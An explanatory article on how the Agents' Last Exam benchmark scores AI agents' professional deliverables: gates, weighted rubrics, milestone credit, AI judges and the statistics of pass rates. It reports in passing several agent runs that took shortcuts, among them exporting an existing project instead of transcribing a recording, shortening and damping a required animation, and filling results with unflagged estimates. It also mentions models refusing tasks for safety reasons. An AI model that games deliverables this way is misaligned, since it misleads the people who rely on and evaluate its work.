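An averaged checklist is a set of yes/no questions, and the score is the share that the work passes. Passing four out of five would give 0.8. The game-copying task uses this kind of checklist, with questions about features such as the map layout and the player's status. All the questions count equally, so a wrong map, which could make the game impossible to finish, lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong number in the status display.

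Overlapping checks can also distort a score. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task at Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI models. The agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. The grader checked the same figures in all three, so one correct answer earned credit several times.

The fourth pattern, averaging over paired files, suits tasks where the deliverable is a folder, such as a set of edited photos. The grader pairs each of the agent's files with its reference, scores every pair in the same way, and takes the mean. The score can depend heavily on how the grader treats missing files. An agent that delivers five perfect photos out of the ten required scores 0.5 if each missing photo counts as 0, but 1.0 if the average covers only the pairs that exist. A gate that requires all ten files would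 remove the ambiguity, but the agent would then get no credit for the five good photos.

Many tasks combine these patterns, for example by putting a weighted rubric behind a gate. Sun and colleagues scanned the public grading code and found that the great majority of graders can return 0 at two or more points before calculating a quality score. This count probably overstates how often experts set professional conditions such as "no collision", because most graders also return 0 if one of their own reference files is missing, and another early 0 may only mean that the output folder is empty.

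### The machining task

The manufacturing/gcode task shows how a gate and a weighted rubric work together. G-code is the list of instructions that moves a cutting machine. PowerMill first checks the agent's toolpath for collisions and gouges, which are cuts into metal that should have stayed. If it finds one, the score is 0. Otherwise the grader compares the simulated part with the reference and applies this formula:

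score = 0.70 × (share of surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of surface within 2.0 mm)

If 80% of the surface is within 0.3 millimeters of the reference and 95% is within 2.0 millimeters, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845.

Any point within 0.3 millimeters is also within 2.0 millimeters, so it counts in both terms and earns full credit. A point between the two limits earns 0.30, and a point farther away earns nothing. Calculating the example this way gives 80% × 1 + 15% × 0.30 = 0.845, the same score as before.

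| Share within 0.3 mm | Share within 2.0 mm | Collision or gouge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | No | 0.845 |
| 80% | 95% | Yes | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | No | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The credit for each point increases in two steps. Reducing an error from 1.9 to 0.4 millimeters earns no extra credit, but reducing it from 0.31 to 0.29 more than triples the credit for that point. A part that is 1 millimeter off everywhere scores 0.30, even though it might not fit the assembly it was made for. It still scores higher than a perfectly shaped part whose toolpath has a single collision.

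### Nearly right and partly done

A partial score can mean that the final result is close to correct, as in the machining formula. It can also mean that the agent completed an early step, or milestone, even if the final result is missing or wrong.

In the June talk that Snorkel AI transcribed, Sun said that ALE grades most tasks on the final deliverable but uses milestones where partial credit is meaningful. If the first step is to download a file, for example, the grader can check for that file and give some credit even if every later step fails. In a game, the milestone might be reaching a particular state.

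The mold-flow task uses both kinds of credit. Its main score depends on how many of the reported values match the solver's. Only if these main results are weak can the agent also earn limited credit for its simulation project, for example when it set up the analysis properly but failed to extract the numbers.

Milestone credit is a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a job. Suppose a job has five steps in a fixed order, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each step it reaches. On average, it will complete 54% of the steps, but it will finish the job only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

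A similar gap appears in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. According to Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), the best agent in the original results completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. Credit for each checkpoint depends on the final state of the computer, so different sequences of actions can earn the same credit.

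Partial credit is most useful when nearly every agent fails. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Fable 5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro did not pass any Last-Exam tasks. Their mean scores were 11.2, 5.2 and 0.9 out of 100. A developer who saw only their pass rates could not tell that some agents got further than others.

Partial credit still makes up much of the top score on the current leaderboard. On the revised task set, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 4 Carbon with full credit on 45.9% of tasks and a mean score of 77.4%. The other 54.1% of tasks must have contributed the remaining 31.5 points, so the agent averaged about 0.58 on the tasks it did not pass, and most of those attempts must have earned some credit. The average isn't enough to tell whether they were near misses or a mixture of good early steps and poor results.

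### One file out of three

Two runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the scoring pattern can matter. In the first, the agent had to turn an orchestral recording into sheet music for 27 instruments, using the notation program Dorico. It had to deliver three files: a PDF of the sheet music, a MIDI file (which stores the notes and timings for each instrument), and a screenshot of the sheet music in Dorico.

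If all three files are present and the screenshot is valid, the grader applies a weighted rubric. Pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics (how loud the music is) for 20%, and instrument assignment and page layout for 10% each. Before comparing the agent's MIDI file with the reference, the grader matches the instrument tracks and moves the notes to a regular time grid, so tiny differences in timing don't count as errors.

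The agent found a matching project in Dorico and exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm that it had delivered the PDF or the screenshot, and the score was 0.

A MIDI file can contain the pitches, rhythms, dynamics and instruments, which together make up 90% of the weight, so the agent may have lost a lot of credit because of the gate. But it exported the file after finding an existing project, so accurate notes might have been poor evidence that it could transcribe a recording.

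The mold-flow run scored 0.476 even though some of its values were estimates. It passed its gates, which reject a results file that is missing, malformed or empty in every field, because the agent had saved a file with numbers in it.

The main comparison checks only the value, so an estimate within 1% of the solver's result earns the same credit as the result itself. Some fields can be estimated well, since a part's volume follows from its geometry, and its weight from the volume and the density of the plastic. Injection pressure is much harder to estimate. The unrounded score, 0.4762, matches 10 correct fields out of 21, although other combinations could also produce it. It doesn't mean that the agent completed 48% of the simulation.

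The file may also be less useful to an engineer than one with gaps, because the engineer would notice a missing clamping force but might use a plausible estimate of it to choose a machine.

Part of the difference between the two scores comes from how the tasks divide results into files. The mold-flow values are all in one file, and the agent can earn credit for some of them without the others. If the task had required separate files for pressures, times and weights, with a gate for each, an agent that left out one file would have scored 0.

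In a third run, the agent produced the right files but much less animation than the task required. It had to make a 3D character reproduce the movements in a reference video of about 13.6 seconds. Its preview lasted about 4 seconds, and the agent had reduced the range of movement so that the character's body would distort less. It scored 0.4285 because both required files existed and the character moved.

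### Missing, malformed and unfinished work

Output with the wrong structure scores 0, as does an empty output folder. An agent that refuses a task or runs out of time therefore still gets a score. If the team left such runs out of the average, an agent could raise its average by delivering nothing on the hardest tasks. But refusals do not always end in a 0. Sun said in the talk published by Snorkel AI that some Claude versions refused tasks for safety reasons and needed several retries.

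If an agent fills in results.json correctly but leaves out a comma, an ordinary parser can't read the file, and the grader may never check the numbers. The agent can catch this error by opening the file with a standard tool before it stops.

Unfinished work can still earn points at the five-hour limit, but the 3.8% of runs that reached it in June averaged 12.5 points less than the rest. Sun and colleagues also give the figures for each tier:

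| | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that reached the limit | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Mean score of those runs | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean score of other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

Timeouts had little effect on the overall average. If the runs that hit the limit had scored as well as the others, the mean across all runs would have risen by about half a point, since 3.8% of the 12.5-point difference is 0.475. This doesn't measure how much extra time would help, because some of the agents were probably stuck and might not have improved with another hour.

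The harnesses differed more. Codex's timed-out runs averaged 35.1 and its other runs 36.8, while Gemini CLI's averaged 3.3 and 35.4. Codex may have saved usable versions earlier, or it may have run out of time on easier tasks. Timeouts were rare enough that some of these averages must come from only a few runs.

The credit for unfinished work depends on the scoring pattern. A results file with only half its values can earn partial credit, but an orchestral score without its PDF earns nothing, even if the music is accurate. When a task requires several files, it therefore makes sense for an agent to save a rough version of each one early and improve them later.

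### The argument over gates

Gates suit work in which one fault makes the rest useless. No workshop would run a toolpath that contains a collision, even if 95% of the surface is right, because the collision can break the cutter and damage the machine. Similarly, an orchestra can't play from a submission that is missing the printed score.

An average can hide such a fault. Shi and colleagues tested this on 38 office tasks by changing the most important number in each deliverable, an error that would make the document useless in practice. The graders, which coding models had written for Scale AI, did not fail any of the altered documents. Thirteen graders detected the error, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

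A gate on the key number would have fixed those 13 cases. The other 25 graders gave the altered document full marks because they missed the change. A gate would help there only if someone also wrote a check that catches the wrong number. The experiment is therefore good evidence for gates on essential facts, but stronger evidence for testing graders with deliberately damaged work.

Strict requirements also make sense when getting the main part of the work right isn't enough. On 18 tasks from two large software projects, METR found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was. Such code doesn't deserve full credit, but a 0 would be too harsh if a programmer could fix the formatting in a few minutes.

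The main problem with gates is that they can hide useful work and real improvement. If a new version of an agent raises the accurate share of its machined surfaces from 30% to 90%, but every toolpath still has one collision, both versions score 0. The developer can't see from the scores that the new version is much closer to producing usable work.

All-or-nothing grading has the same effect, as Shi and colleagues found in one OSWorld 2.0 task. The agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. Two weaker models scored 1 and a leading model scored 0, which doesn't show how much of the job it completed. One task can't show which model is better overall, and most OSWorld 2.0 tasks have many checkpoints.

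A gate can also make a clerical error look like incompetence. An agent might transcribe every note correctly but save the file as transcription.midi instead of transcription.mid. If the grader checks only for the second name, the agent gets the same 0 as one that can't transcribe music.

Such errors are a minority of failures, at least for one agent. Sun and colleagues used AI models to sort the failures of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 10% involved the wrong format, location or structure. In another 17%, the agent stopped early or did not produce a required file. These percentages are rough because they depend on how the models classified each run, and they exclude timeouts. They cover failed tasks in general, so some of these attempts may have earned partial credit.

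A gate for a collision or a missing score is much easier to justify than one for a file name. A client who received a transcription with the wrong file name would normally rename the file, not throw away the transcription. The usual defense of file-name gates is that the instructions specify the names and following instructions is part of the job. This is fair, especially if another program will pick up the file automatically.

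Snorkel AI, which helps fund ALE, argues that gate-and-score grading separates invalid output from valid but incomplete work. It only partly does, because work that passes the gate can also score 0 if none of it is correct. The grader could report more detail without changing the strict score. If a toolpath has a collision, the grader could return the official 0 and also record that the surface would otherwise have scored 0.845. If a required file is missing, it could record which one. Developers would then know what to fix, and unsafe or incomplete work would still get no credit.

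### Who chooses the weights

The experts who define a rubric also choose its weights, subject to the final review that every ALE task goes through. They know the work, but few professionals ever have to decide whether rhythm is worth 30% of a transcription and dynamics 20%. A conductor preparing a concert and a composer checking a draft could reasonably choose different weights.

Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.70 to the share of a part's surface within 0.3 millimeters and 0.30 to the share within 2.0 millimeters. Part A has 80% within the first limit and 95% within the second, so it scores 0.845. Part B has 85% within each limit and scores 0.850. If the weights were 0.60 and 0.40, Part A would score 0.860 and Part B would stay at 0.850. More of Part B's surface is within 0.3 millimeters, but 15% of it is off by more than 2.0 millimeters,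 compared with 5% for Part A. Which is better depends on what the part is for and where the errors are.

Sun and colleagues report no test of how well the weights match professional judgment. They could test this by asking several machinists to rank the same set of imperfect parts and comparing their rankings with the scores. They could also recalculate the results from saved work with different weights, without running the agents again. If the order of the agents hardly changed, the exact weights would matter less.

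The choice of weights does not affect the score of perfect work, because the weights always add up to 1. It can therefore change an agent's mean score but not its pass rate, the share of tasks that receive full credit. Gates can change both, since a deliverable that fails one scores 0 even if it is perfect in every other respect.

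## When an AI model does the judging

Some ALE deliverables, such as a textured 3D model or an animation, are hard to grade with code alone. For these, the grader can use an AI judge, a language or vision model that answers questions about the agent's work. Sun and colleagues permit this only where no code check exists. If a grader can reduce the deliverable to bytes, fields, geometry, the state of a simulated world or the behavior of a program, it must score those directly.

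"Agents' Last Exam" gives three reasons for preferring code to an AI judge. AI companies keep releasing new models, and switching to a new judge could change the order of agents on the leaderboard without anyone noticing. Broad questions such as "does this look right?" are too vague to separate nearly correct work from correct work, which is the distinction a benchmark most needs to make. Code can also regrade saved work for free.

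### How much of ALE uses an AI judge

AI judges help grade 6.8% of the public workflows, and code alone grades the other 93.2%. Sun and colleagues calculated these shares by static analysis. They searched the grading programs, without running them, for direct calls to ALE's shared functions for questioning AI models. They report only percentages, but 10 workflows out of 148 would fit.

The true share could be higher, since the search would miss a grader that contacts a model in some other way. The count also doesn't measure how much each score depends on the AI judge. In one finance task, for example, code checks the agent's workbook, and an AI judge uses a rubric to grade only the written part. The count also excludes the private pool, which is almost seven times the size of the public set.

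6.8% is a small share of the benchmark, but most of these tasks involve creative work. Sun and colleagues publish the questions for six workflows, all of which concern games, 3D graphics or sound. A studio comparing agents on 3D art would therefore depend on AI judges much more than the overall figure suggests.

Overall scores can be close enough for AI-judged tasks to affect the ranking. On the revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. If an AI judge still grades 6.8% of the set, that is about eight tasks.

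Snorkel AI nevertheless describes the graders as deterministic and "not LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). Snorkel AI's archived page for the June set has the same wording, so the wording isn't evidence that the team has since removed the AI judges. Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent, since their comparison of benchmarks lists ALE's method as "deterministic scripts" but mentions AI judges in the entry for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Sun was more accurate in the June talk published by Snorkel AI, saying that the team uses code "wherever possible".

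### One narrow question at a time

To limit the damage a poor judge can do, ALE uses probes, each a narrow question about one visible feature of the deliverable, usually answered yes or no. The task's author writes each probe to suit the software in use and to catch mistakes that agents made in trial runs. The judge typically sees an image of the agent's work beside an image of the reference. Code then combines the answers, so the judge doesn't decide how much each feature counts.

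In the game-copying task, one probe is a gate that tests whether the agent built its copy in RPG Maker XP. The judge is told to look for an "orange sun-like circle" in the top-left corner of the game window. A person with a screenshot could answer this probe, or the ones about the map layout and the player's status, in a few seconds, and two people would rarely disagree.

Sun and colleagues say that every prompt takes this yes/no form, but some of the judging functions they list return grades. Rubrics for written reports can also have graded items.

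### When is work "enough to pass"?

Many of the yes/no probes are much vaguer than the one about the orange circle. In one task, the agent has to wrap a flat image around a 3D model, a process called UV mapping. One of the probes is "Is the texture placement and orientation correct enough to pass?"

Sun and colleagues argue that this wording turns the judge into a comparator, which only has to decide whether the work matches a fixed reference. But "enough" implies that some differences are acceptable, and the probe sets no limit on them. One judge might accept a texture that is up to 5% out of place while another accepts at most 1%, and both would be following the instructions.

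The probe specifies what to check but is loose about what counts as passing, so it only half meets ALE's requirement of an unambiguous rubric tied to something observable. A probe from a task on restoring missing parts of a 3D object is worse: "Is the whole object coherent and complete enough to pass?" This is close to asking whether the result looks right, which the requirement is supposed to prevent.

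Code could also measure several of the features that ALE leaves to AI judges:

| Task | Feature in the probe | Possible code check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a game | The player's status | Compare the stored values for health and other attributes |
| Simplifying a detailed 3D model | A meaningful reduction in detail | Count the polygons, the flat faces that make up the model |
| Simplifying a detailed 3D model | The main silhouettes | Calculate the IoU of the two outlines from several angles |
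| Wrapping a texture | Stretching | Compare each face's area on the model with its area in the flat image |
| Restoring missing parts | The position of the parts | Measure their distance from the reference parts |

The polygon count is the clearest case. The probe is meant to catch an agent that returns the detailed model unchanged, but code could do this by reading the exact number of polygons from the 3D file and requiring, for instance, no more than a tenth of the original number. The probe adds little if the grader already runs such a check.

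The other checks would take more work, because two good models can differ in scale, position and file structure, and the code would have to allow for these differences before comparing them. A probe takes a few minutes to write. Saving effort is a sensible reason to use one, but ALE's rule makes an exception only when no code check exists.

### The skeletal animation task

Code and an AI judge each grade part of the skeletal animation task, in which a 3D character has to reproduce the movements in a reference video. The agent must use the 3D graphics program Blender to give the character a skeleton with 19 bones named exactly as specified, and then animate it. It delivers the editable project and a preview video.

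To pass the gates, a submission must include both files and a nontrivial animated skeleton. Its score then depends on how well the video matches the reference, whether the project produces the same motion as the preview when the grader replays it, how much of the skeleton is present, and the answers to yes/no vision probes. In one probe, the model judges whether the preview matches the reference motion "well enough to pass". In the others, it applies the same standard to whether the replay matches the preview and whether the poses look natural and unbroken.

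Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.4285, although its preview lasted only about 4 of the 13.6 seconds and the agent had damped the movement. Sun and colleagues do not publish the judge's answers for this run. A careful judge would probably fail the clip on matching the reference but could still pass it on the other two probes, because a short clip can match its own project file perfectly and a character that hardly moves rarely ends up in a broken pose. The damping may therefore have earned credit for natural poses even though it made the motion less accurate.

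Code can find the missing seconds without an AI judge by reading the length of the video. Because the bone names are fixed, code could also compare the position of each joint with an expert's animation, frame by frame. This would be more reliable than showing a judge a few still images. As Sun and colleagues point out, a single good-looking frame is only partial evidence, and every frame of a damped animation can look fine.

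### How often AI judges agree with people

Sun and colleagues don't report testing whether ALE's AI judges agree with experts. Other researchers have tested AI judges on similar work, with very uneven results.

AI judges can do well on narrow visual questions. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two designers and an AI judge decided whether pairs of images showed the same subject. The designers agreed with each other on 96.1% of pairs. On the 99 pairs where they agreed, the judge gave the same answer 93.9% of the time. This figure probably slightly overstates how well the judge does, because it leaves out the pairs on which the designers disagreed.

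Agreement is lower when the judge has to choose the better of two results. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), people cast 2,508 votes on pairs of rendered 3D objects, choosing one of the two, a tie or "both bad". Four AI judges matched 62.5% to 64.7% of the votes, and about 73% of those in which the person picked a winner. The judge in *Code4Scene* (2026), which covers 3D scenes built from text descriptions, did better, matching individual preferences 79.4% of the time, close to the 81.0% agreement between people. However, its developers had used all the human ratings to explore possible designs for the judge, so this was not a test on new prompts.

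Giving an AI judge a specific criterion doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In *VisionQ* (2026), AI judges compared the outputs of computer vision methods on one criterion at a time. The best judge agreed with the answer key 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. The key came from claims in published papers, which usually favor the authors' own method, so some of the judge's disagreements with it may have been reasonable.

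Studies of written work offer some support for using yes/no questions. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), AI judges and people checked research reports against detailed criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible answers and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of the drop occurs simply because a third option creates more ways to disagree.

Experts do not always agree on such criteria, which limits what can be expected of an AI judge. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several AI judges marked which rubric criteria were present in answers to 101 professional tasks. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.59. The two best judges averaged about 0.60 with the experts.

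How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on what it is asked to judge. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated the same items on three rubrics. On the most verifiable rubric, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% of the agreement among the people. On the two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%. ALE's probe about the orange circle should belong with the verifiable rubric, and its probe about a "coherent" object with the subjective ones.

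AI judges may also become less reliable as agents improve. *Autorubric* (2026) used two AI judges to check the work of three research systems against 931 criteria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the clearly weakest system but only 0.40 for the strongest. This supports the concern that AI judges struggle to separate nearly correct work from correct work, although the study measured the judges' agreement with each other, not with experts.

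Small error rates can have a large effect on full credit, which normally requires a yes to every probe. Suppose a judge accepts good work 90% of the time on each of three probes, and its errors are independent. A flawless deliverable would then get three yeses only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Such errors are plausible, since AI judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were systematically stricter than experts about whether work met a rubric item.

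### When the judge changes

Strong evidence shows that a new judge can reorder results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and had it score the same proposals. The change replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave identical scores to 93% of all proposals. The two judges in *Autorubric* disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of these, Gemini 3 Flash marked a criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Switching from Claude to Gemini would therefore have raised the share of criteria marked as met by about 11 percentage points without any change in the work.

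Sometimes the change is deliberate. Mercor (2026) introduced a new judge in version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, to give no credit for "scattergunning", or offering many answers in the hope that one is right. The new judge may well be an improvement, but it is another reason not to compare version 1.1 scores with earlier ones.

ALE records the judge's model and prompt with each result, so a change to either should at least be visible. Sun and colleagues say that others can recompute any score from the saved files. This is less certain for an AI judge than for code, because a company can withdraw the model and even the same model can change its answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% of its verdicts when it repeated one test, and Sonnet 4.6 changed 3.6%. Switching from one version to the other reversed the order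 of about 5 of 45 pairs on the leaderboard.

ALE's probes should produce more stable answers than the broader judgments used in most of these experiments. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared narrow and broad judgments across 19 AI judges. When it counted only stable answers, the judges agreed with each other on 93.7% of selected narrow attributes and 77.1% of overall preferences. With a single reading, the figures were 81.0% and 76.7%, so most of the advantage of narrow questions disappeared without the stability check. ALE could add a similar check by asking each probe several times and flagging any that get mixed answers.

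Clearer wording would probably not be enough. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric without human ratings made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. The ALE team would need experts to answer the same probes, which would take fairly little time. With 10 workflows, three probes in each and saved work from 30 agents, an expert would have 900 questions to answer, or 15 hours of work at a minute per question.

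The team should also compare the errors agent by agent, because a judge with good overall agreement can still favor one agent. The judge in *Design Anything, Design at Scale* gave a "same subject" verdict more often than the designers did for all three systems tested, by 2.9 percentage points for two systems and 14.3 for the third.

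## Pass rate, mean score and how precise they are

After an agent has attempted all the tasks, the ALE team summarizes its results with a pass rate and a mean score. The pass rate is the share of tasks that received full credit, and the mean score is the average of all task scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and scores 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. Its pass rate is 50% and its mean score is 65. If the third score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the mean score increases to 72.5 but the pass rate stays at 50%. The mean score can't be lower than the pass rate, because every pass adds the same amount to both, and partial credit adds only to the mean score.

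Pass rate and mean score are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues write that Codex with GPT-5.5 "scores below 50%" on the Near-Term tier, which is true of its pass rate (38.1%) but not of its mean score (64.7). The Daily Californian, in an article excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), explained pass rates as runs with a perfect score "across all tasks", but ALE counts passes one task at a time.

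The safest practice is to report both the average score and the full-pass rate. The ALE team's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), did this in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an average score of 53.6 and a full-pass rate of 30.6%. Quoting only the average makes the model look much closer to finishing the exam than its full-pass rate does.

### What counts as full credit

Sun and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of tasks "receiving full credit", and Snorkel AI calls it "strict success". Neither definition includes a threshold below full credit, such as 0.95, so a pass most likely requires a score of 1. The code may still need to allow for tiny rounding errors, because computers store most decimals only approximately. For example, 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.9999999999999999 in ordinary computer arithmetic.

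Requiring a score of 1 to pass affects some kinds of task much more than others. In the mold-flow task, any value within 1% of the solver's reference earns full credit, so an agent can score 1 without an exact match. In the machining task, an agent scores 1 only if all 10,000 sample points on the surface are within 0.3 millimeters of the reference. If ten points miss that limit but stay within 2.0 millimeters, the score is 0.70 × 0.999 + 0.30 = 0.9993, and the agent fails the task.

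With a threshold of 0.99, the same agent would pass, and so would one with only 98.6% of the points inside the tighter limit. Whether such an agent should pass depends on where the bad points are. Ten bad points may matter more on the edge of a bolt hole than scattered over the part. A common threshold for all tasks would not account for this, but an expert who thinks that 99% of the surface is good enough can write the task's grader so that 99% earns a score of 1.

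Without such adjustments, pass rates partly reflect how experts wrote their formulas. Two equally skilled agents could have different pass rates if one did better on tasks with tolerances and the other on tasks with continuous measures.

### The June 2026 results

The table gives the pass rate (%) and then the mean score for five of the leading agents in June. Codex's overall mean score comes from The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, and the other figures come from Sun and colleagues.

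| Agent | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 24.0 / 42.8 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 | 23.0 / 45.8 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 22.0 / 40.5 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 32.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 | 20.7 / 39.6 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 | 20.4 / 41.8 |

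On the harder tiers, agents passed fewer tasks and also scored lower on the tasks they failed. Codex averaged about 0.43 on the Near-Term tasks it failed, 0.17 on those in Full-Spectrum and 0.11 on those in Last-Exam. These averages are calculated from the pass rate and mean score, as in the earlier example for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Codex has the highest pass rate, but ALE-Claw has the highest mean score. Both use GPT-5.5, so the difference comes from the harness or from chance. Codex's lead in pass rate comes from the Near-Term tier, where it passed the equivalent of 25.5 tasks against 22 for ALE-Claw. ALE-Claw passed slightly more tasks in the other two tiers and had the higher mean score in all three. Cursor with Opus 4.7 is last of the five by pass rate and third by mean score.

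Which order is more useful depends on what happens to the work afterward. The pass rate is the better guide for a company that wants to use deliverables without checking them, because it needs complete successes. If an employee will finish whatever the agent leaves undone, partial results have some value. The mean score captures more of that value, but only crudely, because the same score can mean different things in different tasks.

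### Averages over tasks, workflows and industries

An average also depends on the unit being averaged. According to Sun and colleagues, ALE averages the scores of a workflow's instances to get a workflow score, averages the workflow scores to get an industry score, and then combines the industry scores into results for the 13 larger groups.

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on each of the 18 instances of one workflow and 1.0 on two other workflows with a single instance each. Averaging over the 20 instances gives (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0) ÷ 20 = 0.55. Averaging over the three workflows gives (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.83. The first figure is the agent's average score per instance, while the second gives every workflow equal weight, however many instances of it the team collected.

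Sun and colleagues calculate the overall pass rate in the main results over all distinct tasks, where "task" means an instance, rather than over workflows or industries. A workflow with many public instances therefore counts for more. This choice would matter most in the full collection, where 1,490 instances belong to 960 workflows.

The overall pass rate counts distinct tasks because the tiers overlap. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 passed 22 Near-Term tasks, 13 Full-Spectrum tasks and one Last-Exam task, which add up to 36. Its overall pass rate of 23.0% corresponds to 35 of 152 tasks, so one of the tasks it passed must belong to two tiers and is counted twice in the sum.

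Weighting industries equally would have a much larger effect. In the revised set of 122 tasks, each task counts for 0.8% of the total. If all 13 industry groups counted equally, the only social science task would count for 7.7% and each of the 19 business tasks for 0.4%. One lucky result in social science could then decide the ranking. Counting tasks equally avoids this, but lets the fields with the most tasks dominate the result.

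Scores for a single industry can be very imprecise for the same reason. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged over several harnesses, Sun and colleagues report mean scores of about 55 to 85 in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50 to 55 in business and law, and below 25 in education. They left out transportation because it had too few tasks, but law and education have just as few in the revised set. Each of these three fields has only two tasks, so one success or failure can move its average by 50 points.

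### How much a pass rate depends on the choice of tasks

The public tasks are a sample of the professional work that ALE could have included. With a different sample of similar tasks, every agent would have a somewhat different pass rate. The standard error estimates the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For a pass rate of 24% on 152 tasks, it is √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 152) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 17% to 31%.

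The three best June results, 24.0%, 23.0% and 22.0%, are well inside that range. If the first and third results are independent, their 2-point difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, so it is hardly any evidence that Codex is better than Claude Code with Fable 5.

In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.5 passed 21.1% of the tasks and Grok 4.3 passed 4.3%. This gap of 16.8 points is about four and a half times its standard error, so the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain it.

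The formula probably understates the error in one respect, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. In two public tasks, the agent has to download annual reports from the same website and extract the same kind of data, from 300 reports in one task and 1,500 in the other. An agent that can't handle the website will probably fail both, so together they provide less information than two unrelated tasks would.

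The team also did not choose the tasks at random. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full pool than on the public set, which includes the entire Last-Exam tier. The standard error does not measure this kind of difference, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not remove it.

### Comparing two agents task by task

All the agents attempt the same tasks, so a paired comparison of two agents can be more precise. Only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help to separate them.

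If two agents are equally good, each task that only one of them passes is like a coin toss. Codex passed three more tasks than Claude Code with Fable 5. The evidence for Codex would be strongest if the two differed on only three tasks and Codex passed them all, but one of two equally good agents would win all three 25% of the time by chance. If Codex alone passed 13 tasks and Claude Code alone passed 10, the lead would be the same but the evidence would be even weaker.

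By the same reasoning, a lead of fewer than six tasks in a single-run comparison can't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, no matter which tasks the agents passed. If two agents were equally good, five tasks on which their results differed would all favor the same agent 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A six-task lead is 3.9 percentage points on 152 tasks and 4.9 on 122.

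The lead usually has to be larger, because each agent tends to pass some tasks that the other fails. If two agents disagree on 20 tasks, one of them has to pass at least 15 of those, a lead of ten.

Sun and colleagues publish heat maps of every agent's score on every task, so others could make these comparisons for the June results. Comparing scores as well as passes might settle some close cases, because a task on which one agent scores 0.9 and the other 0.2 would then count as evidence even though neither passed.

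Adding tasks would also reduce the standard error, but halving it would take four times as many. At a pass rate of 24%, running an agent on all 1,490 instances would reduce the error from 3.5 to about 1.1 points. At the June prices of $3 to $10 per attempt, this would cost roughly $4,500 to $15,000 per agent. Berkeley RDI announced in July that it planned to expand ALE to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026. That would reduce the error to 0.6 points if the tasks were independent and an agent attempted them all.

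### No passes in 38 tasks

The Last-Exam tier has only 38 tasks, so each task passed adds 2.6 percentage points to the pass rate. In June, Codex passed none and ALE-Claw passed one, so a single task accounts for the whole difference between their pass rates.

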